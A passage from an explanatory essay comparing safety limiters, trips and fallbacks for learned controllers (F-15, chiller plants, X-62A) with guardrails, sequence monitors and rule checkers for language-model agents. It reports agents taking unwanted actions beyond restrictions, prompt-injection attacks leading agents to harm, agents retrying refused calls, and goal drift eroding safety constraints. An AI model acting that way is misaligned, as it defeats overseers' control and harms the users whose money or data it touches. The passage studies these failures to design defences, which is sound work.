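A jammed surface requires a large, steady correction, which the networks can supply if they build it up gradually. A fixed cap of 52 units would have blocked that correction, and one of 300 would have let most of a hardover through.

The signal to stop learning matters for the same reason as the choice of which command to record in training. While the limiter holds a command back, the error persists, and a network that kept learning would increase its weights to correct an error that the limiter was causing.

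Before any failure, the window moves at only 1 unit a second. At that setting, a command rising at 50 units a second, which the limiter accepts after a failure, would reach the edge in just over a second. When the crew simulates a failure, the limiter switches to a second group of settings for three seconds and then to a third, and these depend on the type and size of the failure. This works in a test because the flight computers create the failure, so its type and size are already known. In an aircraft with real damage, something would first have to identify the damage for the limiter, although the networks themselves needed no such information.

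### What the F-15 flights showed

In simulation, the floating limiter held the peak of the pitch hardover to about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with the aircraft made less stable beforehand, it reduced the peak from 11 g to 2.5 g. The load on the forward fuselage stayed below 80 per cent of the design limit, compared with more than 200 per cent without the limiter.

The engineers most needed to limit structural load, but the aircraft could not limit it directly. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe an attempt to run a load model on board as a safety monitor. The flight computer had too little memory for the model, and they later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough. Instead, engineers simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second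 manoeuvre produced 40 runs. They used the predicted loads to decide which manoeuvres to fly. Larson and colleagues give the cutoff as 80 per cent of the design limit, while Bomben and colleagues give it as 70 per cent. In flight, most loads stayed below 70 per cent, with a few peaks of up to 84 per cent on the ailerons.

The limiter caused no needless trips in normal flying, but during aggressive flying it disengaged the networks in "a few instances", according to Bomben and colleagues, who give no exact count. In simulation, too, it had sometimes disengaged the networks within a few steps of their being switched on. Pilots also could not pull the stick back faster than the limiter's window could follow. The disengagements in flight seem to have come from hard manoeuvring, not from failed networks, so the evidence that the limiter could stop a real hardover comes from simulation.

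The networks helped somewhat when the engineers reduced the aircraft's stability. With a jammed tail surface, however, they made the aircraft more prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses sustain each other. In one tracking task, a pilot's rating for this oscillation in pitch worsened from 2 to 5 when the networks were on. NASA had designed the floating limiter for hardovers, and it was a poor defence against oscillation because it lets a command swing back and forth freely inside the window.

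*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports a similar outcome in formation flights, where pitch control generally improved but roll became prone to oscillation. NASA later tested larger losses of stability. Bosworth found that the networks increased the aircraft's stability margins in these tests, although their weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring.

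### Chillers in two commercial buildings

A chiller plant changes much more slowly than a fighter aircraft, so its controller can take a minute to compute each decision. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built and tested with Trane, which supplies building controls. The controller ran for three months at a university and three months at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

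Every five minutes, the software generated about 100,000 possible sets of commands for the plant. A group of neural networks predicted how much energy each set would use and whether it would break any of 24 limits on measured quantities. The software discarded the sets predicted to break a limit and usually sent the remaining set with the lowest predicted energy use.

Another 59 limits applied to the commands themselves. A program can check these with certainty, whereas a limit on water temperature depends on what the plant does next. To allow for errors in the prediction, the software required

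μ + ασ ≤ *u*,

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ a measure of how far they disagree, α a factor for caution and *u* the limit. If the networks predict a peak of 7 °C on average, σ is 0.4 °C and α is 2, the command fails against a limit of 7.5 °C (illustrative figures), because 7 + 0.8 is 7.8.

This test relies on the networks' predictions, and Luo and colleagues found a serious fault in theirs: the predictions often did not depend on the commands at all. The old rule-based controller had rarely varied many of its commands, so the networks could fit its records from the plant's state alone. In a given state, a filter built on such a network makes the same prediction for every command, so it accepts them all or rejects them all. The disagreement term gives little protection, because all the networks learned from the same records.

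Ordinary accuracy measures did not reveal the fault. The engineers found it by changing one command at a time, such as raising the chillers' target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted effect with what they expected. They then favoured data from the learned controller's own operation, which covered a wider range of commands. But collecting that data meant exploring on a real plant, with no accurate simulator available, while the filter was still learning what the commands did.

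The building's own control system ran separate safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the equipment. If no command was acceptable, the learned controller returned control of the plant to the rule-based controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

The controller could run out of acceptable commands because some of the building managers' rules conflicted. The managers can recognise when something is wrong with a plant, but they had never had to write down all their knowledge as exact rules. Luo and colleagues had to go through the rules with them to find out which ones the plant needed.

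A five-minute cycle would be far too slow for an outer trip in a server hall that can warm by 2 °C a minute, since the hall could gain 10 °C between decisions. The cycle worked in the buildings because the learned controller only chose targets, which ordinary controllers in the plant then tracked.

The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy than the rule-based one at the university and 13 per cent less at the commercial building. It kept within the limits about as often as the rule-based one. Both controllers broke some limits, partly because people had set them too tight, so a breach was not always dangerous.

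The two controllers alternated daily to make the comparison fair. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each changeover from the analysis, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. This is sensible for measuring energy, but it means the savings figures leave out the hours that matter most for judging a fallback.

The 2026 survey still counts this work as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment. It also does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning, because there is no public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there. The data-centre software may have been predictive control instead. The distinction matters little for the layers around the software, because in either case a model fitted to old records can fail to capture the effect of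 the controller's commands.

### Balloons over Kenya

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons steered by rising or sinking into winds that blew in a useful direction. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to choose when to rise or sink. According to *How to Drive a Balloon*, the learned controller kept the balloons closer to their targets and used less energy than the hand-written controller had, and it controlled Loon's fleet over Kenya during the company's first commercial service.

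Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that engineers trained the network on tens of millions of simulated flight hours and wrapped it in "an appropriate safety assurance layer". They first aimed for a drop-in replacement for the existing navigation controller. This is a useful way to introduce a learned controller because limits designed for the old controller's commands may still apply to the new one's.

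Balloons also give a fallback more time than aircraft do, because if the navigation software stops, the balloon drifts away from its target but doesn't immediately fall. The fleet is good evidence that a learned controller could do commercial work, but much weaker evidence about layered limits, since the phrase "safety assurance layer" doesn't specify a threshold, delay or fallback. According to Kowatek's *How stratospheric balloons navigate the skies*, Loon closed in 2021, so the fleet's record won't get any longer.

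### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School rebuilt to fly under experimental control software. In December 2022 learned agents flew it in 12 tests, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Some agents practised long-range air combat and others practised dogfighting, all against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, lists four developers whose software flew in its part of the programme, each time with a safety pilot on board.

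The main protection was a system of automatic trips that dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Because the system stabilises the aircraft first, the pilot doesn't have to take over during a violent manoeuvre.

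Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip, things still seem to get worse at first, then slowly improve. The F-15's simulated trip at 6 g overshot in a similar way, but the margin beyond the threshold was too small. Hobbs and colleagues explain that experiments on the X-62A stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

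In 2022, the Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers to run learned agents but left the trips unchanged. The trip thresholds are based on the aircraft, so engineers did not have to recalculate them for each new agent. The research laboratory says this design let teams change an agent and fly it again within hours.

In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew the aircraft nose to nose. Edwards Air Force Base says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot who waited to see a collision coming almost no time to prevent it.

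The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That is encouraging, but an automatic trip could have disengaged the agent before a pilot needed to. Without the number of automatic trips, nobody can tell whether the agents flew well inside the limits or often reached them.

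The X-62A has since flown harder tasks. In 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* noted that the aircraft's tests had not yet included real sensors or uncooperative opponents. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes flights of an agent that evades missiles, in which engineers again tested updates within hours. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports a further series in which an agent responded to targets from a working airborne sensor. Real sensors add the risk that a false target could lead a sound agent into a bad manoeuvre. The limits on the aircraft's motion would still apply, but they do not detect false targets.

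### Adding a limiter to the same aircraft

A trip on the X-62A ends the test, even when a small correction would have been enough. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a limiter, flown on the same aircraft, that leaves the pilot partly in control. Like a backup barrier function, it measures the safety margin by simulating a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, but it then simply mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. A number λ sets the mixture, from 0, where the pilot's command passes unchanged, to 1, where the backup manoeuvre has full control.

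The limiter reduces the danger of averaging two commands by raising λ as the margin shrinks, so that only the backup command remains at the edge of the safe region. The method also avoids calculating how each small change in the aircraft's state would change the whole simulated path, a slow calculation for such a complicated model.

In 14 tests over five flights, a pilot tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and position, separately and in combination. The limiter prevented every violation. Even if the tests were representative, 14 successes in a row would give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for trips.

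The tests used a human pilot, although Singletary and colleagues also intend the limiter for learned controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning behind a related filter, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. A pilot who deliberately tries to break a limit is a demanding test in one respect, but a learned controller may issue rapid, odd sequences of commands that no pilot would think of.

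The Air Force has started to combine autonomous agents with safety rules. According to the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*, a recent programme installed an agent from an outside developer and tested stronger safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

### Measurable limits and familiar fallbacks

The table compares the three machines whose layers are easiest to tell apart.

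| | F-15 | Chiller plants | X-62A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learned controller does | Corrects roll, pitch and yaw commands | Chooses targets for the equipment | Flies combat manoeuvres |
| Limit on commands | Moving window with an outer range | 59 rules, plus the building system's checks | Safety rules, in recent tests |
| Limit on the plant | Permitted ranges for the aircraft's motion | 24 predicted quantities | More than 200 monitored limits |
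| When control changes hands | After 0.10 s at the window's edge in pitch and 0.25 s in roll and yaw; at once if outside a range | When no command is acceptable, checked every 5 minutes | As the aircraft approaches a limit |
| What takes over | Conventional control laws | Rule-based controller | Automatic stabilisation, then a safety pilot |
| Reported behaviour | A few disengagements, in aggressive flying | Limits kept about as often as before | No use of the pilots' switch in dogfights |

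All three relied on quantities that instruments can measure, such as acceleration or water temperature. Most of the problems arose where the real concern was harder to measure. The F-15's engineers could not monitor structural load reliably on board, so they restricted the manoeuvres beforehand. The building managers knew what a badly run plant looked like but struggled to write rules that described it.

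The F-15 also shows why it helps to limit both the commands and the plant's response. The floating limiter could act on a hardover before the aircraft had moved, but a small command that is harmless in level flight may cause too much acceleration in a 4 g turn, and only a limit on acceleration detects that.

The fallbacks also had the advantage of experience. The rule-based controller had run the chillers before the learned one did, and pilots had flown F-16s for decades, so nobody had to develop a fallback and a learned controller at the same time.

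The F-15 flights were a weaker test of the fallback than they seem, however, because the failures were simulated and disengaging the networks returned the pilot to a normal, undamaged aircraft. Bomben and colleagues ruled out larger simulated failures because the jump back to normal would have been too rough. If a surface had really jammed, the conventional control laws would have taken over an aircraft that was still damaged, perhaps just as the pilot had come to depend on the networks to help control it.

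## Limits and trips for language-model agents

The controllers on the F-15, the X-62A and the chillers sent numbers to machinery. A language model produces only text, so a surrounding program, called the host, turns some of that text into actions. The host gives the model a list of tools, such as one that searches a catalogue and one that places an order. When the model's output names a tool and supplies the details, the host runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An agent may repeat this cycle hundreds of times in one task.

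An agent's tool calls (requests to run a tool) pass through the host, so engineers can limit them much as they limit commands to a fan. The plant is whatever the tools can change, such as bank accounts, databases and files. No sensor measures harm to these directly, so engineers have to measure a proxy, such as euros spent or records deleted.

### Where each layer sits

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey, divide an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. They place permissions and runtime checks at the acting stage, where a refusal can still prevent the effect, and logging at every stage. For an agent that buys a company's supplies, the layers could look like this:

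| Layer | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can search and order, but has no tool for changing the list of suppliers | Limiter |
| Caps on spending and request rate | The host refuses orders beyond a set sum an hour or a set number a minute | Limiter |
| Check before each tool call | The host refuses an order to an unknown supplier | Limiter |
| Approval of irreversible steps | The host holds a non-refundable order until a person agrees | Limiter |
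| Monitoring of the whole action sequence | A separate program looks for trouble across many calls | Alarm, or trip if it can pause the agent |
| Withdrawal of credentials | The bank stops accepting the agent's card | Trip |
| Shutdown | The host stops the agent and everything it has started | Backstop |

Refusing a command is easier with a language-model agent than in an aircraft, because the company's situation usually doesn't change if the host declines to place an order. A limiter can therefore include a person who takes an hour to answer. Refusal is riskier halfway through a task. If an agent has cancelled one flight and the host then refuses to let it book another, the traveller has no flight.

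People call many of these layers limits whether or not they leave the agent in service. *AgentWall* (2026) describes software that allows a tool call, denies it or asks a person, and also caps the rate of requests. The agent keeps running in every case, so these are limiters. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes caps on an agent's attempts, running time and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and a rule that halts a run after a set number of attempts that change nothing. Limits like these are trips when they end the run.

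*Bounded Loops* distinguishes a declared bound from one that the software enforces. If the host checks a declared budget of 100,000 tokens only between attempts, and one attempt can use 30,000 (illustrative figures), the run can use almost 130,000.

### A purchasing agent, worked through

Suppose the host caps the purchasing agent's spending at €1,000 an hour. A separate program reads the payments from the bank and withdraws the agent's payment access if they reach €1,500 in an hour. (All figures for this agent are illustrative.)

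One day the cap fails after a software update, and the agent places orders as fast as the payment service accepts them, at €2,000 a minute. Withdrawal takes five minutes, because somebody has to read an alert, log in and cancel the card. Total spending can then reach

1,500 + 5 × 2,000 = €11,500.

If the company can afford to lose only €3,000, the time available for the withdrawal is

(3,000 − 1,500) / 2,000 = 0.75 minutes, or 45 seconds.

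The 45 seconds start with the payment that brings the total to €1,500 and end when the bank refuses the next payment. If the bank's list of payments is 30 seconds old when the program reads it, only 15 seconds remain, so the withdrawal has to be automatic. A single €200 order could also cut the 45 seconds to about 39 by taking the total from just under €1,500 to almost €1,700. Without a limit on order size, one €5,000 order would exceed every figure in the plan before the trip could act.

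No threshold is low enough to allow for a five-minute withdrawal, since the same subtraction as for the server hall gives 3,000 − 10,000 = −€7,000. The company can instead slow the spending. If the bank accepts no more than €300 a minute from this card, a five-minute withdrawal holds the total to €3,000. The bank has to enforce this limit itself, because the update that broke the cap could also break a second limit in the same software.

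The cap and the trip should both count spending over the last 60 minutes. If the cap instead resets on the hour, the agent can spend €1,000 at 10:59 and another €1,000 at 11:01 without exceeding the cap, but the trip counts €2,000 and withdraws the card.

Payments in progress cause a similar error. If the agent has spent €900 and sends three orders for €100 at once, a cap that counts only finished payments approves all three, and the total reaches €1,200. The cap should reserve the money for each order before sending it. The spending ledger in *TrustBound* (2026) does this for each payment attempt. If a task has claimed money before the allowance ends, the system keeps that money reserved afterward, because it may already be spent or on its way. If the order's outcome is unknown, releasing the reservation too early would let the agent spend the same allowance twice.

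Withdrawing an agent's authority works only if something checks that authority at each payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

After the trip, the company's money is safe but its purchasing is half finished. The fallback could be a clerk, who needs a list of open orders to avoid placing them again or missing a delivery. The trip should also latch, so that the card stays blocked when the hourly total falls. Otherwise, a company with a 45-second withdrawal could lose another €3,000 each hour until someone repaired the cap.

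### Fifty agents and one budget

A company that runs many agents can exceed its budget even if each one stays within its own cap. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. The company could tolerate a loss of $250,000 after refunds and other recoveries. A price alert then made all the agents more likely to buy at the same time.

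| Control | Average loss, as a multiple of what the company could tolerate |
|---|---|
| Separate limits for each agent | 2.4 |
| Halt when the observed loss reaches the limit, with no lag | 1.03 |
| The same, with a lag of 50 time steps | 2.2 |
| Shared ledger that reserves the likely loss before each order | about 0.48 |

The halt is a trip, and its lag was as long as the rush of orders, so it came too late to prevent much of the loss. The comparison puts the trip at a disadvantage because its threshold was set at the tolerable loss, with no margin below it. But no threshold would let a trip do what the ledger does, which is refuse an order that would exceed the budget before anyone places it.

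The ledger let through all the routine orders placed before the rush, but only 14 per cent of those placed during it. It also depends on charging the right amount for each order. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charged 52 per cent of an order's value, a cautious estimate of the part the company could not recover. If an order that nobody can cancel is recorded as refundable, the recorded total can stay within budget while the company loses more than it can tolerate.

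### How AgentSpec checks a tool call

Money is easy to count, but many harmful actions have no natural quantity. For these, engineers can write rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a rule language that they built into LangChain, a widely used toolkit for making agents. A rule for the purchasing agent might look like this (illustrative):

```
rule @inspect_large_order
trigger PlaceOrder
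check order_above(200)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the software evaluate the rule, here an order that the host is about to place. The check is a short piece of code that returns true or false, and a rule with several checks acts only if all of them are true. The response can be to ask a person, run a preset action, send the model a description of the problem so that it plans again, or end the task. Ending the task is a trip, while the other responses leave the agent in service. Planning again is the weakest response because it relies on the model that made the bad request.

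Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 750 prompts that asked a coding agent to do something risky, with 30 prompts in each of 25 categories. They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks, then examined each flagged program themselves and let the harmless ones run.

| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| The agent did not try to run a program | 328 |
| A rule flagged the program, and the reviewers stopped it | 275 |
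| A rule flagged the program, and the reviewers found it harmless | 58 |
| No rule flagged the program | 89 |

About one flag in six was a false alarm. Every prompt asked for something risky, so the rate would probably be different in ordinary work.

Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught more than 90 per cent of unsafe programs, but in their table the rules flagged only 333 of 422, or 79 per cent. Much of the difference is probably due to two categories in which the agent wrote 58 programs without the fault the prompts had asked for. Without those programs, the rate is 333 of 364, or 91 per cent. Of the 31 remaining misses, 22 were in a single category, so the average over all categories is a poor guide to how well the rules catch any one risk.

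The evaluation also covered 250 hazardous household tasks for a robot and eight driving scenarios. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none, and the car obeyed the traffic laws in all eight scenarios. A single rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 of the household hazards. This rule also stops the robot from watering a new houseplant until somebody adds the plant to the list.

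Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a language model, flagged 87 per cent of the risky code. Some of its other rules were crude, such as one that banned the robot from pouring at all and one that made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres. Both might score well on a test that contains only hazards, which is a reason to test every set of rules on ordinary tasks too.

The checks took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for code and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, in tasks that lasted 25.4 and 9.82 seconds respectively. *AgentWall* reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds. A check that calls a language model is much slower. *VIGIL* (2026) reports an average of 4.38 seconds for each recorded run, 92.5 per cent of it spent on a single model call. That delay is small if the agent waits for the verdict, but the purchasing agent would spend another €146 if it kept spending €2,000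 a minute in the meantime.

### Rules that look back

Whether a tool call is safe often depends on earlier events. Deleting a file is fine if its owner approved the deletion, and a duplicate payment is wrong only because the first was already made. Rules for such cases need a trustworthy record of those events.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded agent runs. One requires approval before any destructive action. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks, in which planted instructions had led the agent to do something harmful. But they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). In banking, they flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

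The main cause was that the records contained no approvals, so a rule that required one flagged every action of the type it covered. Legitimate banking work consists largely of moving money, and without approvals the rule could not distinguish it from theft. As an illustration, an agent that does 200 harmless tasks a day would raise about 59 false alarms at the overall rate, and a person who spends two minutes on each would need almost two hours. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

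Their figures also show how little warning a sequence monitor may give. It flagged 52.4 per cent of successful attacks before the final harmful call, 17.7 per cent only at that call, and the rest not at all. When it gave advance warning, the median lead was one tool call. With so short a lead, a monitor that only sends someone a message will usually be too late, so the host has to hold the next call until the monitor has finished.

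In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker that keeps its own record of events. It allows a tool call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it and every check runs without an error. It therefore refuses any call that no rule mentions. AgentSpec allows such a call by default, because it intervenes only when a rule's conditions are true. Refusing by default is safer when the engineer has forgotten a case, but it also blocks useful work that the rules fail to cover.

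Each approval in LeanGuard covers one exact action and can be used only once. If a customer confirms an order for €40 of paper, the agent can't use that confirmation for a €400 printer or for a second order of paper. The checker also records each call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a one-time action whose outcome is still unknown.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the checker's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested five models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect without the checker and none with it. The checker stopped 1,702 calls across two sets of runs. The absence of forbidden calls follows from the design, since the host runs only what the rules allow, so it does not show that the rules are right. A language model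 helped draft the rules, and people corrected them by hand.

### How much useful work the limits cost

The measured cost ranges from nothing to most of the agent's work, depending mainly on what the limits forbid.

| Test | Tasks completed without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe household tasks, Wang and colleagues | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Customer service, refusals without reasons, Sankar and colleagues | 72.7% | 68.9% |
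| Customer service, refusals with reasons, Sankar and colleagues | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Seven applications with read-only permissions, Sankar and colleagues | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| The telecom application alone, with the same permissions | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The overall drop in success of 1.8 points for refusals with reasons could be due to chance, and results varied by type of task. Success fell by 7.9 points in retail tasks and rose by about 2.5 points in airline and telecom tasks.

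Under the read-only permissions, agents could look up records but not change them. They completed as many ordinary telecom tasks as before because those tasks seldom required a change, whereas completion of travel, finance and legal tasks fell to zero. Half of the tasks that agents could no longer complete were medical ones in which they weren't allowed to register the patient. The same permissions cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. But as Sankar and colleagues acknowledge, a company that wants its agent to book travel has to allow some changes, and then can't count on the same protection.

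Giving a reason for each refusal is an easy improvement. Without reasons, the agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 different actions, often by sending the same request again, compared with 719 blocked calls for 526 actions when reasons were given. An agent that repeats a refused call resembles the trolley that kept driving back into its limiter. A host can count the repeats and pause the agent after, say, five.

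Limits can also improve an agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks before tool calls can raise the number of completed tasks by preventing bad database changes that the agent could not recover from. This is plausible where the rules describe how to do the job properly. For example, a rule that makes an agent look up an order before changing it helps both the customer and the company.

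A tight spending cap can save money but also block useful requests. In tests of a payment policy, *APEX* (2026) reports 27.3 per cent less spending, a saving of $150, but only 52.8 per cent of requests succeeded because the policy blocked those over budget. Whether the saving was worthwhile depends on the value of the blocked requests, which neither percentage measures.

### OpenAI's pause and its sequence monitor

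OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's use of a trip on one of its own agents, an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, changed both the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

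Pausing access is the outermost kind of trip, since it stops both useful and harmful work. OpenAI used the pause partly to improve the controller, by turning the observed failures into new tests and training the model to remember instructions over long runs, where it had done this less well than in short ones.

The new outer layer is a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and looks for signs that the model is going beyond a restriction. OpenAI uses it because steps that look acceptable individually can together have a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the actions and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. It therefore works as a trip for one session, so a failure there need not stop other users' work.

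The weak point of this arrangement is the reset, because the user who decides whether to restart the agent also wants the task finished. After an agent has worked for two days, that user has a strong incentive to click "continue". In the planned flight test with a neural network, the safety pilot could take control from the engineer who had switched the network on. A company could similarly require a second person to approve the restart after a serious alarm, while letting users clear minor ones.

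OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate or weigh it against the number of false alarms. A replay also may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices are partly random. If a run raises no alarm, someone has to read the log to find out whether the monitor missed something or the model did nothing wrong.

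When OpenAI published this account, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and the company had observed no serious circumvention. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still adjusting them to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment moves a trip threshold, so the replayed tasks have to be rerun enough times to distinguish a real improvement from chance.

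## Where the comparison with engineered protection fails

Layered limits work on a generator partly because generators have some convenient properties. A server hall shares most of them, and a language-model agent shares few. The argument for putting learned controllers behind the same kind of layers depends on these premises:

- the harm follows a quantity that an instrument can measure in time;
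- engineers know how much of that quantity the plant can withstand, and for how long;
- the quantity can't rise faster than a known rate;
- the controlled thing doesn't change its behaviour because of the limits;
- the layers fail separately;
- stopping is safe;
- each layer has a known failure rate.

If all the premises hold, engineers can put the layers in the right order and estimate how often harm will still get through. If one is false, the layers can still be useful, but engineers can no longer do whatever depended on that premise. For example, they can't calculate a margin without knowing the rate of rise.

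| Premise | Generator | Learned cooling controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm measurable in time | Yes, through current and voltage | Yes, through temperature | For money, yes; for leaked secrets or bad advice, no |
| Known damage curve | Yes, approximately | Roughly, as a temperature at which harm begins | Rarely |
| Known fastest rise | Yes, from the winding and the exciter | Yes, until somebody adds servers | No, unless something outside the agent slows its actions |
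| No response to the limits | Yes | Mostly, though training can adapt it to them | No |
| Separate failures | Mostly | Yes, if the trip has its own sensor and hardware | Only if the agent can't alter the layers |
| Safe to stop | For the machine, though the grid loses support | Yes, with a thermostat ready | Often, but it may leave a task half done |
| Known failure rates | Yes, for relays | For the thermostat and switch, but not for the network | Seldom |

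### Harm that shows too late

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Flight tests establish the angle at which this happens, and a sensor measures the current angle many times a second. The difference is the stall margin. A flight computer can push the nose down while some margin is left, before the controller's mistake hurts anyone.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no such margin. Suppose software advises doctors every four hours on a patient's fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and the first sign of harm from a bad dose takes 24 hours to appear. (These and all later figures for hospitals, server halls and purchasing agents are illustrative.) The patient receives five more doses before anyone sees the sign. Even then the cause is uncertain, because patients with sepsis often get worse on the right dose too. Blood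 pressure responds much sooner, but it is only a proxy, because a drug can raise it to its target while reducing blood flow to some organs.

A hospital could look for harm across many patients instead. If 20 per cent die under ordinary care and the software raises this to 22 per cent, the hospital needs about 3,200 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. By then, about 64 more patients will have died than would have under ordinary care.

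The remaining option is to limit the software's advice. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a project that uses experts' knowledge to define safety rules for such software. A rule can cap a dose or forbid a sudden change in it. But its threshold comes from clinical judgement rather than a measured damage curve, and no backup trip can act on the harm itself.

Language-model agents have the same problem with everything except simple totals such as money. A 40-character secret key is shorter than most emails, so a cap on how much data an agent sends won't stop it from leaking the key. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a computer outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a key, summarises them and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step is routine, and a filter that searches for the exact key may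 miss a reworded or encoded version.

The Cordon software records which results the agent derived from which, so it can detect that a message came from a file containing a secret before the message goes out. This is a useful proxy, but it has only two values, yes or no, so engineers can't set a lower threshold for a limiter and a higher one for a trip.

Other failures never produce a clear event. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) lists drifting goals, repeated retries without progress and gradual erosion of safety constraints in situations where ordinary software would crash or report an error. A monitor that checks for missing heartbeats would not detect these failures.

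### Damage done in one step

The margin calculation for a trip works for a generator and a server hall because currents and temperatures take time to rise. But a single command can delete a database, with no level between "safe" and "harmed" at which a trip could act, so only a check before the command runs can prevent the harm.

Many of the tools that agents use can take irreversible actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to software. They put 333 in the lowest class, which includes read-only tools, and 115 in the highest, for actions that nobody can undo. Those 115 make up 57 per cent of the tools outside the lowest class.

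These are draft ratings, and the count covers tools, not how often agents use them. The count may also be too low. When one author reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, he rated 67 tools higher than the draft and six lower.

One reply is that software can restore the missing delay. Cordon changes files in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is finished, it checks all the changes and messages together, then either releases or discards them. In tests on 45 risky workflows, agents without protection caused a forbidden effect every time. Versions of existing defences that Chen, Dong and colleagues built for comparison stopped 14 workflows in time, and Cordon stopped all 45.

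Forty-five successes rule out only miss rates above about 6 per cent (by the calculation used earlier for trips), and only for similar workflows. Average task time fell by about a quarter, but that figure excludes time waiting for people's approval, which could matter more to a company than computing time.

The purchasing agent with the broken cap spent €11,500 at €2,000 a minute before anyone could block its card. If every order had waited ten minutes in a queue, the queue's total would have reached €1,500 after 45 seconds, and somebody would have blocked the card five minutes later. The queue would then have held €11,500 of orders, but none would have reached a supplier.

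This works only if the trip counts the orders in the queue. If it still counts payments at the bank, it has nothing to count for ten minutes and then takes as long to react as before, so the company loses the same €11,500. The queue also has to run on separate software from the cap.

Some tasks can't be delayed. An agent negotiating a price needs an answer to each message before it writes the next, and a quotation may expire within minutes. Once a message has gone out, Cordon can record it and help people make amends, but can't retract it.

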